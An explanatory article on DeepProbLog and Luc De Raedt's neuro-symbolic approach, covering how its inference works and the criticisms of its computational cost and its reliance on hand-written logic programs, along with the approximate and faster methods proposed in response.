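# Criticisms of Luc De Raedt's neuro-symbolic approach and the responses to them

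## How DeepProbLog works and what De Raedt claims for it

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning such as logic. Neural networks learn from examples and do well at perception, such as reading handwriting. Logic derives conclusions from rules that a person can read and change. Luc De Raedt, a professor of computer science at KU Leuven in Belgium and a guest professor at Örebro University in Sweden, has spent much of his career combining logic with learning, and argues that the combination also needs probability. His group's best-known system is DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018). Critics of his approach mostly target this system, and their objections are hard to judge without knowing how it reaches an answer.

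### ProbLog and the neural predicate

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, an older logic programming language. A ProbLog program consists of facts, which can each have a stated probability of being true, and rules. The group's usual example is a burglar alarm. A burglary happens with probability 0.1, an earthquake with probability 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, all independently. Under the rules, either event sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it. A user then poses a query, the statement whose probability the system has to compute, which here is "Mary calls".

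Every way of setting the three facts to true or false describes one possible world, and multiplying the probabilities of its settings gives the probability of that world. The rules make the query true in three of the eight worlds:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears the alarm | Probability of this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
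| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

The total, 0.14, is the probability that Mary calls. This calculation is called weighted model counting, which means adding up the probabilities of all truth assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Here the formula is "Mary hears the alarm, and there is a burglary or an earthquake".

In ProbLog, a person writes the 0.1 next to "burglary", or the system learns one fixed number for it. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the number instead, and the number can differ for each input. The group calls a statement of this kind a neural predicate. For example, the probability of "This image shows a 4" is whatever the network outputs for the digit 4 when it receives that image. The network's outputs only have to form a probability distribution, which a final softmax layer ensures by turning raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one.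 The rest of ProbLog is unchanged. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic and the network as black boxes to each other, since the logic receives ten probabilities but has no access to the network's weights, and the network has no access to the rules.

The standard test task for such systems is MNIST addition, after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of digit images, and the only label is their sum. Nobody tells the system which digit either image shows. Apart from the network itself, the whole solution takes two statements, given here with descriptive names:

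```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, D1), digit(B, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The top line declares the neural predicate, in which a network called "reader" takes an image and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The line below it defines addition. The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so the line says that A and B add up to Sum if A shows some digit D1, B shows some digit D2, and Sum equals D1 + D2.

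### One query in four steps

A user can give DeepProbLog an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 and ask for the probability that the digits add up to 1. In the extended account of the system by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), the neural network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image a probability of 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. Manhaeve, Marra and De Raedt describe the four steps that come next in *Approximate Inference for Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming*.

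The system first works backwards from the query to find proofs, which are sets of facts from which the rules derive the query. There are two proofs here. Either the first image is a 0 and the second a 1, or the first is a 1 and the second a 0. The digits 2 to 9 are excluded because no pair containing them can sum to 1, which is also why the probabilities quoted for each image do not add up to one.

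Next the system rewrites the proofs as a single logical formula: (first is 0 AND second is 1) OR (first is 1 AND second is 0).

Then it compiles the formula into alternatives that cannot be true together, so that their probabilities can be added. This is necessary because proofs can overlap. In the burglary example, a burglary proves that the alarm sounds and so does an earthquake. Adding their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, gives 0.3, but that counts the worlds with both events twice. Compilation rearranges the formula into "a burglary, or else no burglary and an earthquake", which gives the correct probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. In the slides of *How to make logics neurosymbolic*, De Raedt, Marra and colleagues mark this step as "computationally expensive".

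What comes out is an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications with the network's probabilities at the bottom. Every AND has become a multiplication and every OR an addition. Evaluating the circuit from the bottom up gives

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5.

The structure of the circuit depends on the sum in the query, not on the images. Two single digits have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, so the system can compile 19 circuits once and reuse them for every pair of images.

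### Learning to read digits from their sums

The system also uses this circuit to train the network. Because the circuit contains only additions and multiplications, the system can compute its gradient, which is how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. If the network raised its probability that the first image is a 0, the query's probability would rise by 0.6 times that increase, because the circuit multiplies this input by 0.6. For "the first image is a 1", the factor is only 0.2. Standard backpropagation then applies the chain rule to these numbers to work out how to adjust the network's weights.

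Suppose the label confirms that the sum is 1. Training then pushes the query's probability from 0.5 towards 1 by minimising its negative logarithm. The reading "first image is 0" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.5, or 96 percent, and the reading "first image is 1" accounts for the other 4 percent. After the gradient passes through the softmax layer, the update is exactly the one the network would receive if somebody had labelled the first image as 96 percent a 0 and 4 percent a 1. DeepProbLog therefore uses the logic to derive a soft label for each digit from the label for the sum.

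That works once the network can partly recognize the digits, but an untrained network gives the two readings roughly equal probability. Other examples help it start learning. A sum of 0 has only one proof, 0 + 0, and a sum of 18 has only 9 + 9, so these labels determine both digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, that had to predict the sum directly from the two images. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 97.2 percent accuracy and the plain network 93.5 percent. With 300 pairs, the figures were 67.2 and 23.6 percent, although DeepProbLog's result had a spread of 25 points across runs. The trained digit reader also reached 93.4 percent on sums of two-digit numbers without further training. DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition, while the plain network had to learn it as well as learn to read the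 digits. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct rule helps when someone can supply one, and on this task it helped a lot, especially when examples were scarce.

### Why the number of proofs explodes

Two proofs are easy to handle, but a sum of 9 has ten, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. (Manhaeve and colleagues incorrectly give the number as 9.) Each extra digit multiplies the count by ten, so a sum of 99 has 100 possible pairs with two-digit numbers, and a sum of 999 has 1,000 with three-digit numbers. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) use a less extreme example, 1720 + 2196 = 3916, in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*. The label 3916 is compatible with 3,917 pairs of numbers, one for each first number from 0 to 3916, and only one of those pairs is in the pictures.

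Checking any single pair is trivial, but covering all of them takes a lot of computation. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), who built a competing system, point out in *DPNL* that a rule may be easy to apply to one complete set of readings while all the readings that give the right answer are far harder to represent or add up.

DeepProbLog's inference is weighted model counting, which is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, a task for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Finding one solution does not reveal how many others there are. Maene and colleagues prove that computing the exact gradient for training is just as hard, because the gradient for one fact equals the query's probability when that fact is certainly true minus its probability when the fact is certainly false. In the alarm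 example, two more rounds of weighted model counting give the probability that Mary calls as 0.5 if there is an earthquake and 0.05 if there is not, so the gradient for "earthquake" is 0.45.

Hardness in this sense is a worst-case property. Unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong, no method is fast on every program, but there may still be fast methods for particular programs. For example, schoolchildren add long numbers column by column, carrying as they go, without listing all the pairs that give the same total. Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks permit an efficient computation or a compact representation. For any given task, it is therefore an open question how much of the computation the problem requires and how much DeepProbLog's method adds.

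### De Raedt's claims

De Raedt accepts this drawback for the sake of a principle. In the position paper *Neuro-Symbolic = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic*, De Raedt, Manhaeve and colleagues argue that a combination of two frameworks should include each of them in full as a special case. Otherwise, some of the abilities it was meant to combine have been lost. DeepProbLog meets this requirement. Without neural predicates, a DeepProbLog program is an ordinary ProbLog program, and if the probabilities are also removed, it is a pure logic program. A program consisting of a single neural predicate is a neural network classifier.

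De Raedt and his colleagues argue that many rival systems fail the test. Some use logic during training to penalize outputs that break a rule. The trained network tends to respect the rule but may still violate it, and it cannot carry out a logical derivation. Others rebuild the reasoning procedure out of neural components and change the meaning of the logic in the process. The position paper compares nine systems on three criteria (neural networks as a special case, logic as a special case, and the use of probability), and only DeepProbLog meets all of them. Its designers chose the criteria, so the result is best read as a statement of what they were trying to build. The test also concerns only what a system can express, so a system can pass it and still be too slow to use.

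One reason to use probability is convenience, since the probability of the training examples is a smooth function that gradient descent can maximise. Another reason concerns meaning. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic AI*, Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues (2022) contrast probability with fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. Suppose a statement b has the value 0.3. "b and b" is logically the same statement, so its probability is also 0.3. One common version of fuzzy logic multiplies the two values and gets 0.09, so the result depends on how the rule is phrased. Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues concede that fuzzy methods generally require less computation.

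More recently, De Raedt has looked for what the competing systems have in common. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) define neurosymbolic inference in general as a sum, over all interpretations, of the product of a logic function, which indicates whether an interpretation satisfies the formula, and a belief function, which gives the interpretation's weight. Weighted model counting is the special case with finitely many interpretations. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 systems into this definition, including DeepProbLog, so an objection that the sum takes too much computation may apply to many other systems too.

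De Raedt's claims about explanation are more modest than the field's publicity. WASP, the Swedish research programme that hosts his guest professorship, promises "explainable, trustworthy, and safe systems" in its summary of a keynote he gave in 2025. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), he said that a proof is "in a sense" the explanation of what it proves and can be part of an explanation in a combined system, but that it does not let him look deep inside the network. For the query above, the system could report that it read the images as 0 and 1, and that this reading accounts for 0.48 of the 0.5. He also said that a user can impose constraints on learning and know that the model will satisfy them, which "gives you some trust". In the addition program, the arithmetic is always right, but the sum will still be wrong if the network misreads a 7 as a 1.

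In the same interview, De Raedt told Demers that combining logic, probability and neural networks should bring their strengths together, but he acknowledged that "you also inherit their weaknesses" and that the full combination requires a lot of computation. Manhaeve and colleagues had already listed scalability as an open problem in 2022, along with the assumption in many systems that the user supplies the logic. De Raedt still pursues this goal, however, and in WASP's *WASF 2026 explores the foundations of neurosymbolic AI* he objects that large language models call on outside tools and solvers in a way that is "largely ad hoc and lacks formal guarantees".

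DeepProbLog has drawn three main criticisms. The first is that exact inference, which computes a query's probability from all its proofs, is too slow and scales badly. The second is that people must write the logic programs by hand, so someone must already know the rules. The third is that the explanations may be misleading, because a network can reach correct answers through intermediate values whose meanings don't match their names.

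## The cost of exact inference and the attempts to reduce it

In October 2026, Valentin and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with their own system DPNL and several others on MNIST addition with longer numbers. The table gives each system's accuracy on new sums and its average reasoning time per training example.

| System | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
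| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91.0%, 0.478 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| DPNL (exact) | 91.0%, 0.030 s | 87.4%, 0.478 s | 83.2%, 6.134 s | timeout |
| DPNL (stopped early) | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.027 s | 82.7%, 0.265 s | 72.3%, 1.945 s |
| DPLA* | 89.5%, 0.026 s | 83.7%, 0.124 s | timeout | timeout |
| Scallop (top-k) | 82.6%, 0.024 s | 75.2%, 0.952 s | timeout | timeout |
| A-NeSI ("explain" variant) | 89.5%, 0.021 s | 77.1%, 0.022 s | 65.8%, 0.027 s | 70.2%, 0.035 s |

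De Raedt's group developed DPLA*, an approximate version of DeepProbLog, and other groups developed the approximate systems Scallop and A-NeSI. DeepProbLog is as accurate as DPNL on two-digit numbers but cannot finish training on three-digit ones. DPLA* can handle three digits but not four. A-NeSI runs on eight-digit numbers, and its reasoning takes hardly any longer on them than on two-digit ones.

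A-NeSI's low accuracy on three and four digits is mostly due to short training. Valentin and colleagues note that its developers reported 92.6 percent on four digits after 100 passes through the data. Valentin and colleagues trained every system for longer on eight digits, which explains why A-NeSI does better there than on four. DPNL's small lead at eight digits means little because the spread in its accuracy across runs was 26 points, compared with 3 for A-NeSI.

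A critic can argue from such results that exact inference is hard in general, that the tasks people care about are among the hard cases, and that approximation makes some of these tasks feasible only by giving up what exactness was supposed to offer. If all three claims are true, De Raedt's approach either is limited to small problems or loses its main attraction. The first claim is a theorem, so the argument depends on the other two.

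### Which tasks are really hard

The column method that children learn for multi-digit addition also gives the exact probability of a sum with little computation. Working from right to left, a program keeps only two running probabilities, one that all columns so far match the label with a carry and one that they match without a carry. In each column, the incoming carry and the first number's digit determine the second number's digit. That leaves at most 20 combinations per column, or 160 for eight-digit numbers, even though 100 million pairs of numbers add up to 99,999,999.

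DeepProbLog's timeouts on this task therefore come from collecting all the proofs before calculating anything. DPNL computes the same probabilities without doing so. It fixes one digit at a time and uses a checking procedure, called an oracle, to determine whether the label is now certain, impossible or still undecided. For example, if the label ends in 6 and DPNL has fixed the last digits of two four-digit numbers as 3 and 4, the sum must end in 7 whatever the other six digits are, so DPNL can discard a million combinations at once. Exact DPNL still scales much worse than the column method, since each extra digit made it 13 to 16 times slower.

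Some of DeepProbLog's cost is unrelated to the number of proofs. Valentin and colleagues also tested the systems on identifying plant species from three leaf features, a task with at most 120 combinations of feature values. DeepProbLog took just over an hour and reached 43 percent accuracy, while exact DPNL took ten minutes and reached 81 percent. Both systems calculate exact probabilities, so the difference in accuracy must come from the implementation or the training set-up.

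Other tasks do seem to be hard for exact methods, such as deciding from images of digits whether a completed 9×9 Sudoku grid is valid. There are 10^81 ways to read the grid, and exact DPNL timed out. When Valentin and colleagues stopped it early, it reached 75.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The critics' claim about hard cases is right for some tasks, but the field's standard test is poor evidence for it.

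### Training on the most probable proof

De Raedt's group began to approximate inference in 2021, when Manhaeve and colleagues introduced DPLA*, which looks for the most probable proof and trains the network on that proof alone. The search adapts A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. At each step, it extends the most promising partial proof, judged by the probabilities of the facts already in it and an estimate for the missing facts. If the estimate is never too low, the search always finds the most probable proof. The group preferred an estimate that assumes the missing facts will be about as probable as those already used. This estimate lacks that guarantee but makes the search considerably faster while the network is inaccurate.

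One proof should be enough by the end of training, because the pictures show only one pair of numbers and a perfect network would give that pair all the probability. Exact inference shares the credit among all the readings, but DPLA* gives all of it to the most probable one. If the network gives a wrong reading the highest probability early in training, DPLA* reinforces that reading and then selects it again.

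This happened in the group's own experiments, where plain DPLA* averaged 77.4 percent on three-digit numbers, with a spread of 33 points over five runs, because some runs never found a good solution. Manhaeve and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, training the network beforehand on only 16 labelled digits, raised the average to 88.9 percent and cut the spread to 1.6 points. The second, borrowed from reinforcement learning, gave a bonus to digits that the search had rarely chosen. It needed no labels and reached 93.4 percent on two-digit numbers, close to the 95.2 percent of exact inference, but the system considered so many proofs early on that training on three-digit numbers became infeasible.

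In return, DPLA* was up to two or three orders of magnitude faster than exact inference in some cases, and it sped up further as the network improved. On handwritten formulas such as 3 × 2 + 5, exact DeepProbLog could handle at most three symbols, while DPLA* handled every formula in the dataset, up to seven symbols long.

Scallop keeps the k most probable proofs instead of one. Valentin and colleagues object that k sets the number of proofs but not the size of the error, which depends on the total probability of the discarded proofs. Early in training, the discarded proofs can account for nearly all of the query's probability. If an untrained network considers every digit equally likely, the three best proofs for a sum of 999 account for 0.3 percent of it.

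### Sampling with limits on the error

Choosing solutions at random avoids reinforcing the network's existing predictions. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet, De Raedt and colleagues, 2024) introduced EXAL, a method that does this in three steps. The EXPLAIN step samples explanations, which assign true or false to every variable so that the formula is satisfied. It picks values at random, fills in whatever follows from them, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. AGREE then weights each explanation by the probability the network gives it, and LEARN trains the network on the weighted explanations as if they were labels.

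EXAL also provides limits on its error. The total probability of the sampled explanations cannot exceed the query's true probability, so it is a lower limit. Sampling explanations of the query's negation gives an upper limit in the same way. In the query about a sum of 1, a sample containing only 0 + 1 gives a lower limit of 0.48, and adding 1 + 0 raises it to the exact value of 0.5.

EXAL reached 73.3 percent accuracy on adding 15-digit numbers after 199 minutes of training. A-NeSI reached 75.9 percent but needed 1,980 minutes on the same hardware. Both results are about as good as the task allows, since a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on single digits gets all 30 digits right only 74 percent of the time.

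Verreet and colleagues also tested path-finding on maps from the computer game Warcraft. The network takes a picture of a map as input, predicts how hard each square is to cross, and learns only from the easiest route between two corners. A prediction counts as correct only if the entire route is right. On 12×12 maps, EXAL and A-NeSI both reached about 94 percent. On 30×30 maps, EXAL reached 80.9 percent, plain A-NeSI 17.1 percent, and A-NeSI combined with a sampling-based training method 67.6 percent, with a spread of 37 points. EXAL trained in 84 minutes on the large maps and A-NeSI in 2,640, but they ran on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable.

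These results depend partly on samplers suited to each task. For addition, Verreet and colleagues used a parallel version of EXPLAIN that samples digits. For the maps, they started with costs that made the known route the cheapest, then changed them at random as long as that route remained the cheapest. For an arbitrary formula, finding even one explanation can be difficult, and they acknowledge that sampling explanations is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They also expect EXAL to do badly when there are many explanations and only one is useful for training.

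DPNL's early-stopping mode also computes lower and upper bounds on the probability. The lower bound is the probability of everything it has confirmed, and the upper bound adds the probability of everything still undecided. With up to four digits, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of exact DPNL, and at four digits it was 23 times faster. An approximation can therefore guarantee a limit on its error, and training doesn't necessarily need the exact probability.

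### How good the approximate gradients are

Training needs a useful gradient, and De Raedt's group has studied how hard one is to compute. In a 2024 study, Maene and colleagues proved that computing exact gradients is as hard as exact inference. They also proved that approximating gradients to within a small relative error with high probability is NP-hard in general.

The simplest approximation is to draw readings from the network's own probabilities and check which ones give the right sum. If an untrained network gives all digits equal probability, a random reading of two four-digit numbers adds up to 3916 about once in 25,500 tries, so the network learns nothing from most samples. As the network improves, correct sums become common and sampling starts to work. Maene and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes tractable once one solution has most of the probability. In their experiment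 on four-digit addition, sampled gradients were useless at first and became accurate after about 700 training steps. However, the training used exact inference, so the experiment doesn't show that sampling alone could have trained the network to that point. They also proved that, in the worst case, the share of facts the network may still get wrong shrinks as the formula grows, so for large problems sampling may only become reliable when the network has little left to learn.

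Their alternative, WeightME, samples only from assignments that satisfy the formula, in proportion to their probability. In the alarm example, an earthquake has a probability of 0.2, but among the worlds in which Mary calls its share is 0.10 out of 0.14, or 71 percent. WeightME estimates this share from samples and compares it with the original probability:

0.71 / 0.2 − 0.29 / 0.8 ≈ 3.2.

This is the gradient of the logarithm of the query's probability, and it matches the exact value, 0.45 / 0.14. Under mild assumptions, the number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the formula. Each sample still requires solving a logical satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

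Maene and colleagues compared WeightME with existing approximations on 274 formulas from an annual model-counting competition and 100 instances based on rules for self-driving cars. They chose competition formulas that exact solvers could handle, so that they knew the true gradients. They then scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched the true gradient's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. WeightME averaged between 0.72 and 0.82 on the three competition years and 0.96 on the driving rules. Fuzzy logic that multiplies truth values scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on the competition formulas and 0.92 on the driving rules. Drawing 10,000 samples from the starting probabilities scored below 0.04 on all four sets. Using the single most probable solution, as DPLA* does, scored 0.61 on the driving rules and timed out on at least one formula from every competition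 year.

The group then checked whether the fast approximations were good enough to train with. They took 33 of the easier competition formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables, and gave each method up to 10,000 steps to maximize each formula's probability. None of the fast methods could do so consistently. The group left out WeightME and other methods that search for a satisfying assignment, because those would pass trivially.

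The best evidence for the critics' claim about approximation comes from De Raedt's own group, which found that the fast methods failed on problems where exact inference was still feasible. However, Maene and colleagues acknowledge that competition formulas may not resemble the tasks that neuro-symbolic systems usually face. Both A-NeSI and EXAL also learned 15-digit addition about as well as possible.

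### Making exact inference faster

Other work from the group and its collaborators keeps inference exact but makes it faster, for example by evaluating arithmetic circuits more quickly. According to AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), training repeats the weighted model count thousands of times, and each evaluation of a large circuit is slow. The circuit's connections are irregular, so the usual software visits the nodes one at a time and makes little use of graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when doing many similar calculations at once.

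In *KLAY* (2024), De Raedt's colleagues Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires rearrange the circuit into layers. Each layer depends only on the one below it, so a GPU can calculate all the nodes in a layer together. Their system, KLay, also merges duplicate parts of the circuit. On a circuit with about 1.1 million nodes for 12×12 Warcraft maps, one evaluation with its gradient took 11,485 milliseconds with the usual method on a CPU and 1.59 milliseconds with KLay on a GPU. Most of the gain came from the new arrangement, because KLay took only 18.55 milliseconds on the CPU. The usual method was slower on the GPU than on the CPU, at 18,931 milliseconds.

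In DeepProbLog, KLay reduced the time for one pass through the training data from 242 seconds to 1.3 for single-digit addition, and from 323 seconds to 1.3 for two-digit addition. It does not make building the circuit easier, which remains #P-hard. The addition circuit grows from 776 nodes for one digit to 12,660 for two and about a million for three, so faster evaluation only postpones the problem. DeepLog (2025), by Derkinderen and colleagues, applies the same approach more generally. Valentin and colleagues describe it as an abstract machine for neuro-symbolic programs that runs extended circuits on GPUs.

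*DeepStochLog*, by Winters, Marra, De Raedt and colleagues, avoids the computationally demanding compilation by assigning probabilities to the rules of a grammar. Each step of a derivation chooses one rule from several alternatives, so two different derivations can't both happen and the system can add their probabilities. DeepProbLog can't do this when proofs overlap. DeepStochLog also stores intermediate results to avoid deriving them again.

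On three-digit addition, DeepStochLog answered a query in 4 milliseconds on average, while DeepProbLog took 200. On four-digit addition, it took 5.7 milliseconds and reached 92.7 percent accuracy, while DeepProbLog timed out. It could also classify the papers in two citation networks of around 3,000 documents each, which DeepProbLog could not do. However, some of DeepStochLog's derivations reach a dead end and their probability is lost, so the total can be less than one. Correcting this takes a lot of computation, and Winters and colleagues leave the correction out because users often want only the most likely derivation.

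A narrower method handles arithmetic on uncertain whole numbers. Existing systems compute the probability of each possible sum of two such numbers by going through every pair of values, which takes about N² operations when each number has N possible values. In *A Fast Convoluted Story*, De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires use the fast Fourier transform to get the same result in about N log N operations. For four-digit numbers, N² is 100 million, while N log N is on the order of 100,000. They report that inference and learning become several orders of magnitude faster. But N grows tenfold with each added digit, and in long chains of calculations the range of possible values can grow so fast that exact inference becomes hard again.

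De Raedt does not expect a general solution to the difficulty of probabilistic inference. In 2025, Demers asked him about the criticism that neuro-symbolic AI could lose both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of symbolic reasoning. He agreed that this was a risk. He said that probabilistic inference is hard, "so you cannot really avoid that", and that the answer is "to build specific solutions for specific cases". His example was the neurosymbolic automaton (NeSyA), which one of his students had just presented and which he described as really efficient. An automaton reads a sequence step by step and keeps track only of its current state.

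He also blamed part of the problem on engineering, since neural networks became popular only after people had spent years getting them to run on GPUs and building tools such as TensorFlow. KLay's results support this. His advice to build specific systems is harder to reconcile with his principle that a combination should include logic and neural networks in full. DeepStochLog and the method for whole numbers are fast partly because they don't cover everything that DeepProbLog can express.

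## The need for hand-written logic programs

Faster inference only helps users who have a program. To build a DeepProbLog system, a user may have to supply rules, a list of concepts with their possible values, and probabilities. For MNIST addition, the user supplies the addition rule and the list of digits from 0 to 9, and the system learns the probabilities by learning to read the images.

DeepProbLog can also learn probabilities that don't depend on an image. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the training sums with random numbers and added the fact "this label is noise" to the program, leaving the system to learn its probability. When 40 percent of the labels were random, the system estimated the probability at 41.5 percent. When 80 percent were random, it got 73.2 percent of clean test sums right, compared with 46.4 percent for the program without the extra fact. But someone had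 to suspect that the labels were noisy and write the rules for handling noise.

Critics can object to this division of labour. The method needs a correct program, and for many tasks writing one takes a lot of work, or is impossible because nobody knows the rules. When a program is easy to write, as it is for addition, the task may be too simple to test the method well.

### What a correct program costs

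*From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić et al., 2024), a survey De Raedt co-wrote, acknowledges that low-quality rules produce a low-quality model. It adds that the networks could not learn their subtasks without the logic program, because nobody labels the concepts directly.

A program can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, examined a task in which a decision tree from a plant database identifies a species from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. They looked at photographs for which Scallop named the right species but the tree named a wrong one when Google's Gemini read the same three features. People who checked these photographs judged Scallop wrong about the edge 58.8 percent of the time and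 the shape 60 percent, and they hardly agreed with one another about the texture. The tree relies on features that many of the photographs don't clearly show, and Scallop's network had learned to report whatever features led to the right species.

Writing the rules is only part of the work in DeepProbLog. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, implemented the same four tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. Their group develops DomiKnowS, a Python framework in which users state logical constraints on a network's outputs. In DeepProbLog, the rules for addition were very short, but the user had to write code that turned the raw data into queries in exactly the required form. For a task about properties of number lists, Sinha and colleagues wrote eight versions of the final rule in DeepProbLog, one for each combination of properties and relations, but a single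 general rule in Scallop. In another task, they had to merge two constraints into one DeepProbLog query because the system could not train on a separate label for each.

They conclude that the field needs a new language designed around learning, and that keeping to classical logic limits what a framework can support. De Raedt, by contrast, holds that the combined system should still contain the original logic in full. His choice gives every program a precise meaning, but users have to learn logic programming to benefit from it.

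The four tasks also support the complaint about simplicity. One is addition, and the others use randomly generated vectors standing for people and places, lists of six numbers, and artificial images with the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" Even on these images, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds to train on each example, while Scallop took 13 and DomiKnowS took 81. On addition, DeepProbLog was slightly faster than Scallop. Success on such tasks doesn't show that people could write good programs for harder ones.

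### Replacing the training instead of the program

Stein and colleagues propose keeping the program and dropping most of the training. A foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, names the concepts in the input, and an ordinary program computes the answer from them. They compared this with Scallop and ISED, both of which train networks through a program. The trained systems were ahead by 11 percentage points on sums of five digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves. The foundation models were ahead by 39 points on family relationships described in text and 15 on questions about pictures of simple objects.

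Part of the trained systems' lead came from fitting the quirks of a dataset. After Stein and colleagues added slight noise to the images, accuracy on handwritten formulas fell by 21 points for the trained systems and by 6 for the foundation models. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the remaining gaps are probably smaller now. They did not test DeepProbLog, but it trains its networks in a similar way.

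If Stein and colleagues are right, there is less reason to train a digit reader through a logic program. But DeepProbLog already learns the digit reader by itself, and their proposal still requires someone to write the program. They say the remaining problem is "determining which symbols and what program to use for a problem". Their results also favour having a program. On questions about family relationships, Gemini with a program stayed accurate as the questions required more steps, while Gemini reasoning in words fell behind.

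### Leaving gaps in the program

With a neural predicate, the user doesn't have to write rules for what a 7 looks like. A program sketch also lets the user leave out part of the reasoning. The user writes most of the program and leaves gaps that neural predicates learn to fill.

Manhaeve and colleagues tried this with bubble sort, a method that goes through a list comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping them where necessary. Each pass moves the largest remaining number to the end. They wrote the whole procedure except for the decision whether to swap. With descriptive names, the part around the gap is:

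```
step(Left, Right, Left, Right) :- \+ swap(Left, Right).
step(Left, Right, Right, Left) :- swap(Left, Right).
```

The symbol "\+" means "not", so the two numbers keep their order unless "swap" is true. A network supplies the probability of "swap", and the only labels are correctly sorted lists.

Suppose the input is 8, 2, 4 and the label is 2, 4, 8. If the program didn't swap 8 and 2, the 8 would stay at the front and could not end up last, so it must swap them. For the same reason, it must then swap 8 and 4. The next pass compares 2 and 4 and must leave them alone. Only one of the eight possible sequences of decisions gives the labelled result, and its probability is

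P(swap 8, 2) × P(swap 8, 4) × (1 − P(swap 2, 4)).

If an untrained network gives every swap a probability of 0.5, the product of the three probabilities starts at 0.125, and training pushes it towards 1. The network therefore learns all three comparisons from the sorted list.

After training on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted every test list correctly, including lists of 64 numbers. An earlier sketching system, differentiable Forth, did the same after training on lists of two or three numbers, but after training on lists of four, it sorted only 49 percent of eight-number lists correctly.

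The network learned to compare two numbers, and its programmers supplied the rest of the sorting procedure. A second sketch, which left more for the network to learn, solved short word problems containing three numbers. It chose the order of the numbers, two arithmetic operations and whether to swap the numbers before the second operation, which gives 192 possible combinations. With 300 training problems, DeepProbLog reached up to 96.5 percent accuracy, but someone still had to know that every problem fits this pattern. Marra and colleagues concede that the user of a sketch must know roughly how the program should look, and that leaving more out makes the search larger.

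### Learning the rules from data

A system can also try to find the rules itself. Marra and colleagues illustrate this with ProbFOIL, which can learn what a grandparent is from a family tree. It starts with the rule that everyone is everyone's grandparent and adds conditions until the rule covers some examples and no counterexamples. One result is "X is a grandparent of Z if X is the mother of Y and Y is the mother of Z". ProbFOIL then looks for more rules to cover the remaining examples.

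Searching for rules is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 possible conditions, there are 100 million ways to fill a rule with four of them. A neural network can learn which candidates to try first, which often makes the search several orders of magnitude faster, but such networks sometimes need millions of training examples.

Many neuro-symbolic systems avoid the search by generating all the rules that fit a template and learning a probability for each. Wrong rules end up with low probabilities but stay in the program. If 1,000 irrelevant rules each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of supporting the same false conclusion, that conclusion would have a probability of about 63 percent. Marra and colleagues warn that the combined effect of such rules can be substantial.

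Maene and De Raedt's *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (2023) presents DeepSoftLog, a system that can match different names. In ordinary logic, a rule about a "grandfather" doesn't apply to a fact about a "grandpa", because the names differ. DeepSoftLog can represent each name as a vector, a list of learned numbers, and match two names with probability e^(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors. Identical vectors match with certainty, and a distance of 0.69 gives a probability of 0.5. The match then counts as one more uncertain fact in the proof.

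This also allows the system to learn rules. A user can supply a template such as "A(X, Y) if B(X, Z) and C(Z, Y)", in which A, B and C are vectors without fixed meanings. Training can move A and C towards "is located in" and B towards "is a neighbour of", which gives the useful rule of thumb that a country is on the same continent as its neighbour. On the hardest of three tests about the locations of countries, DeepSoftLog scored 97.9 out of 100, compared with 56.7 for the Neural Theorem Prover, which pioneered the technique. The best system without templates scored 95.1. However, the countries and relations were already symbols, so no network had to recognize anything.

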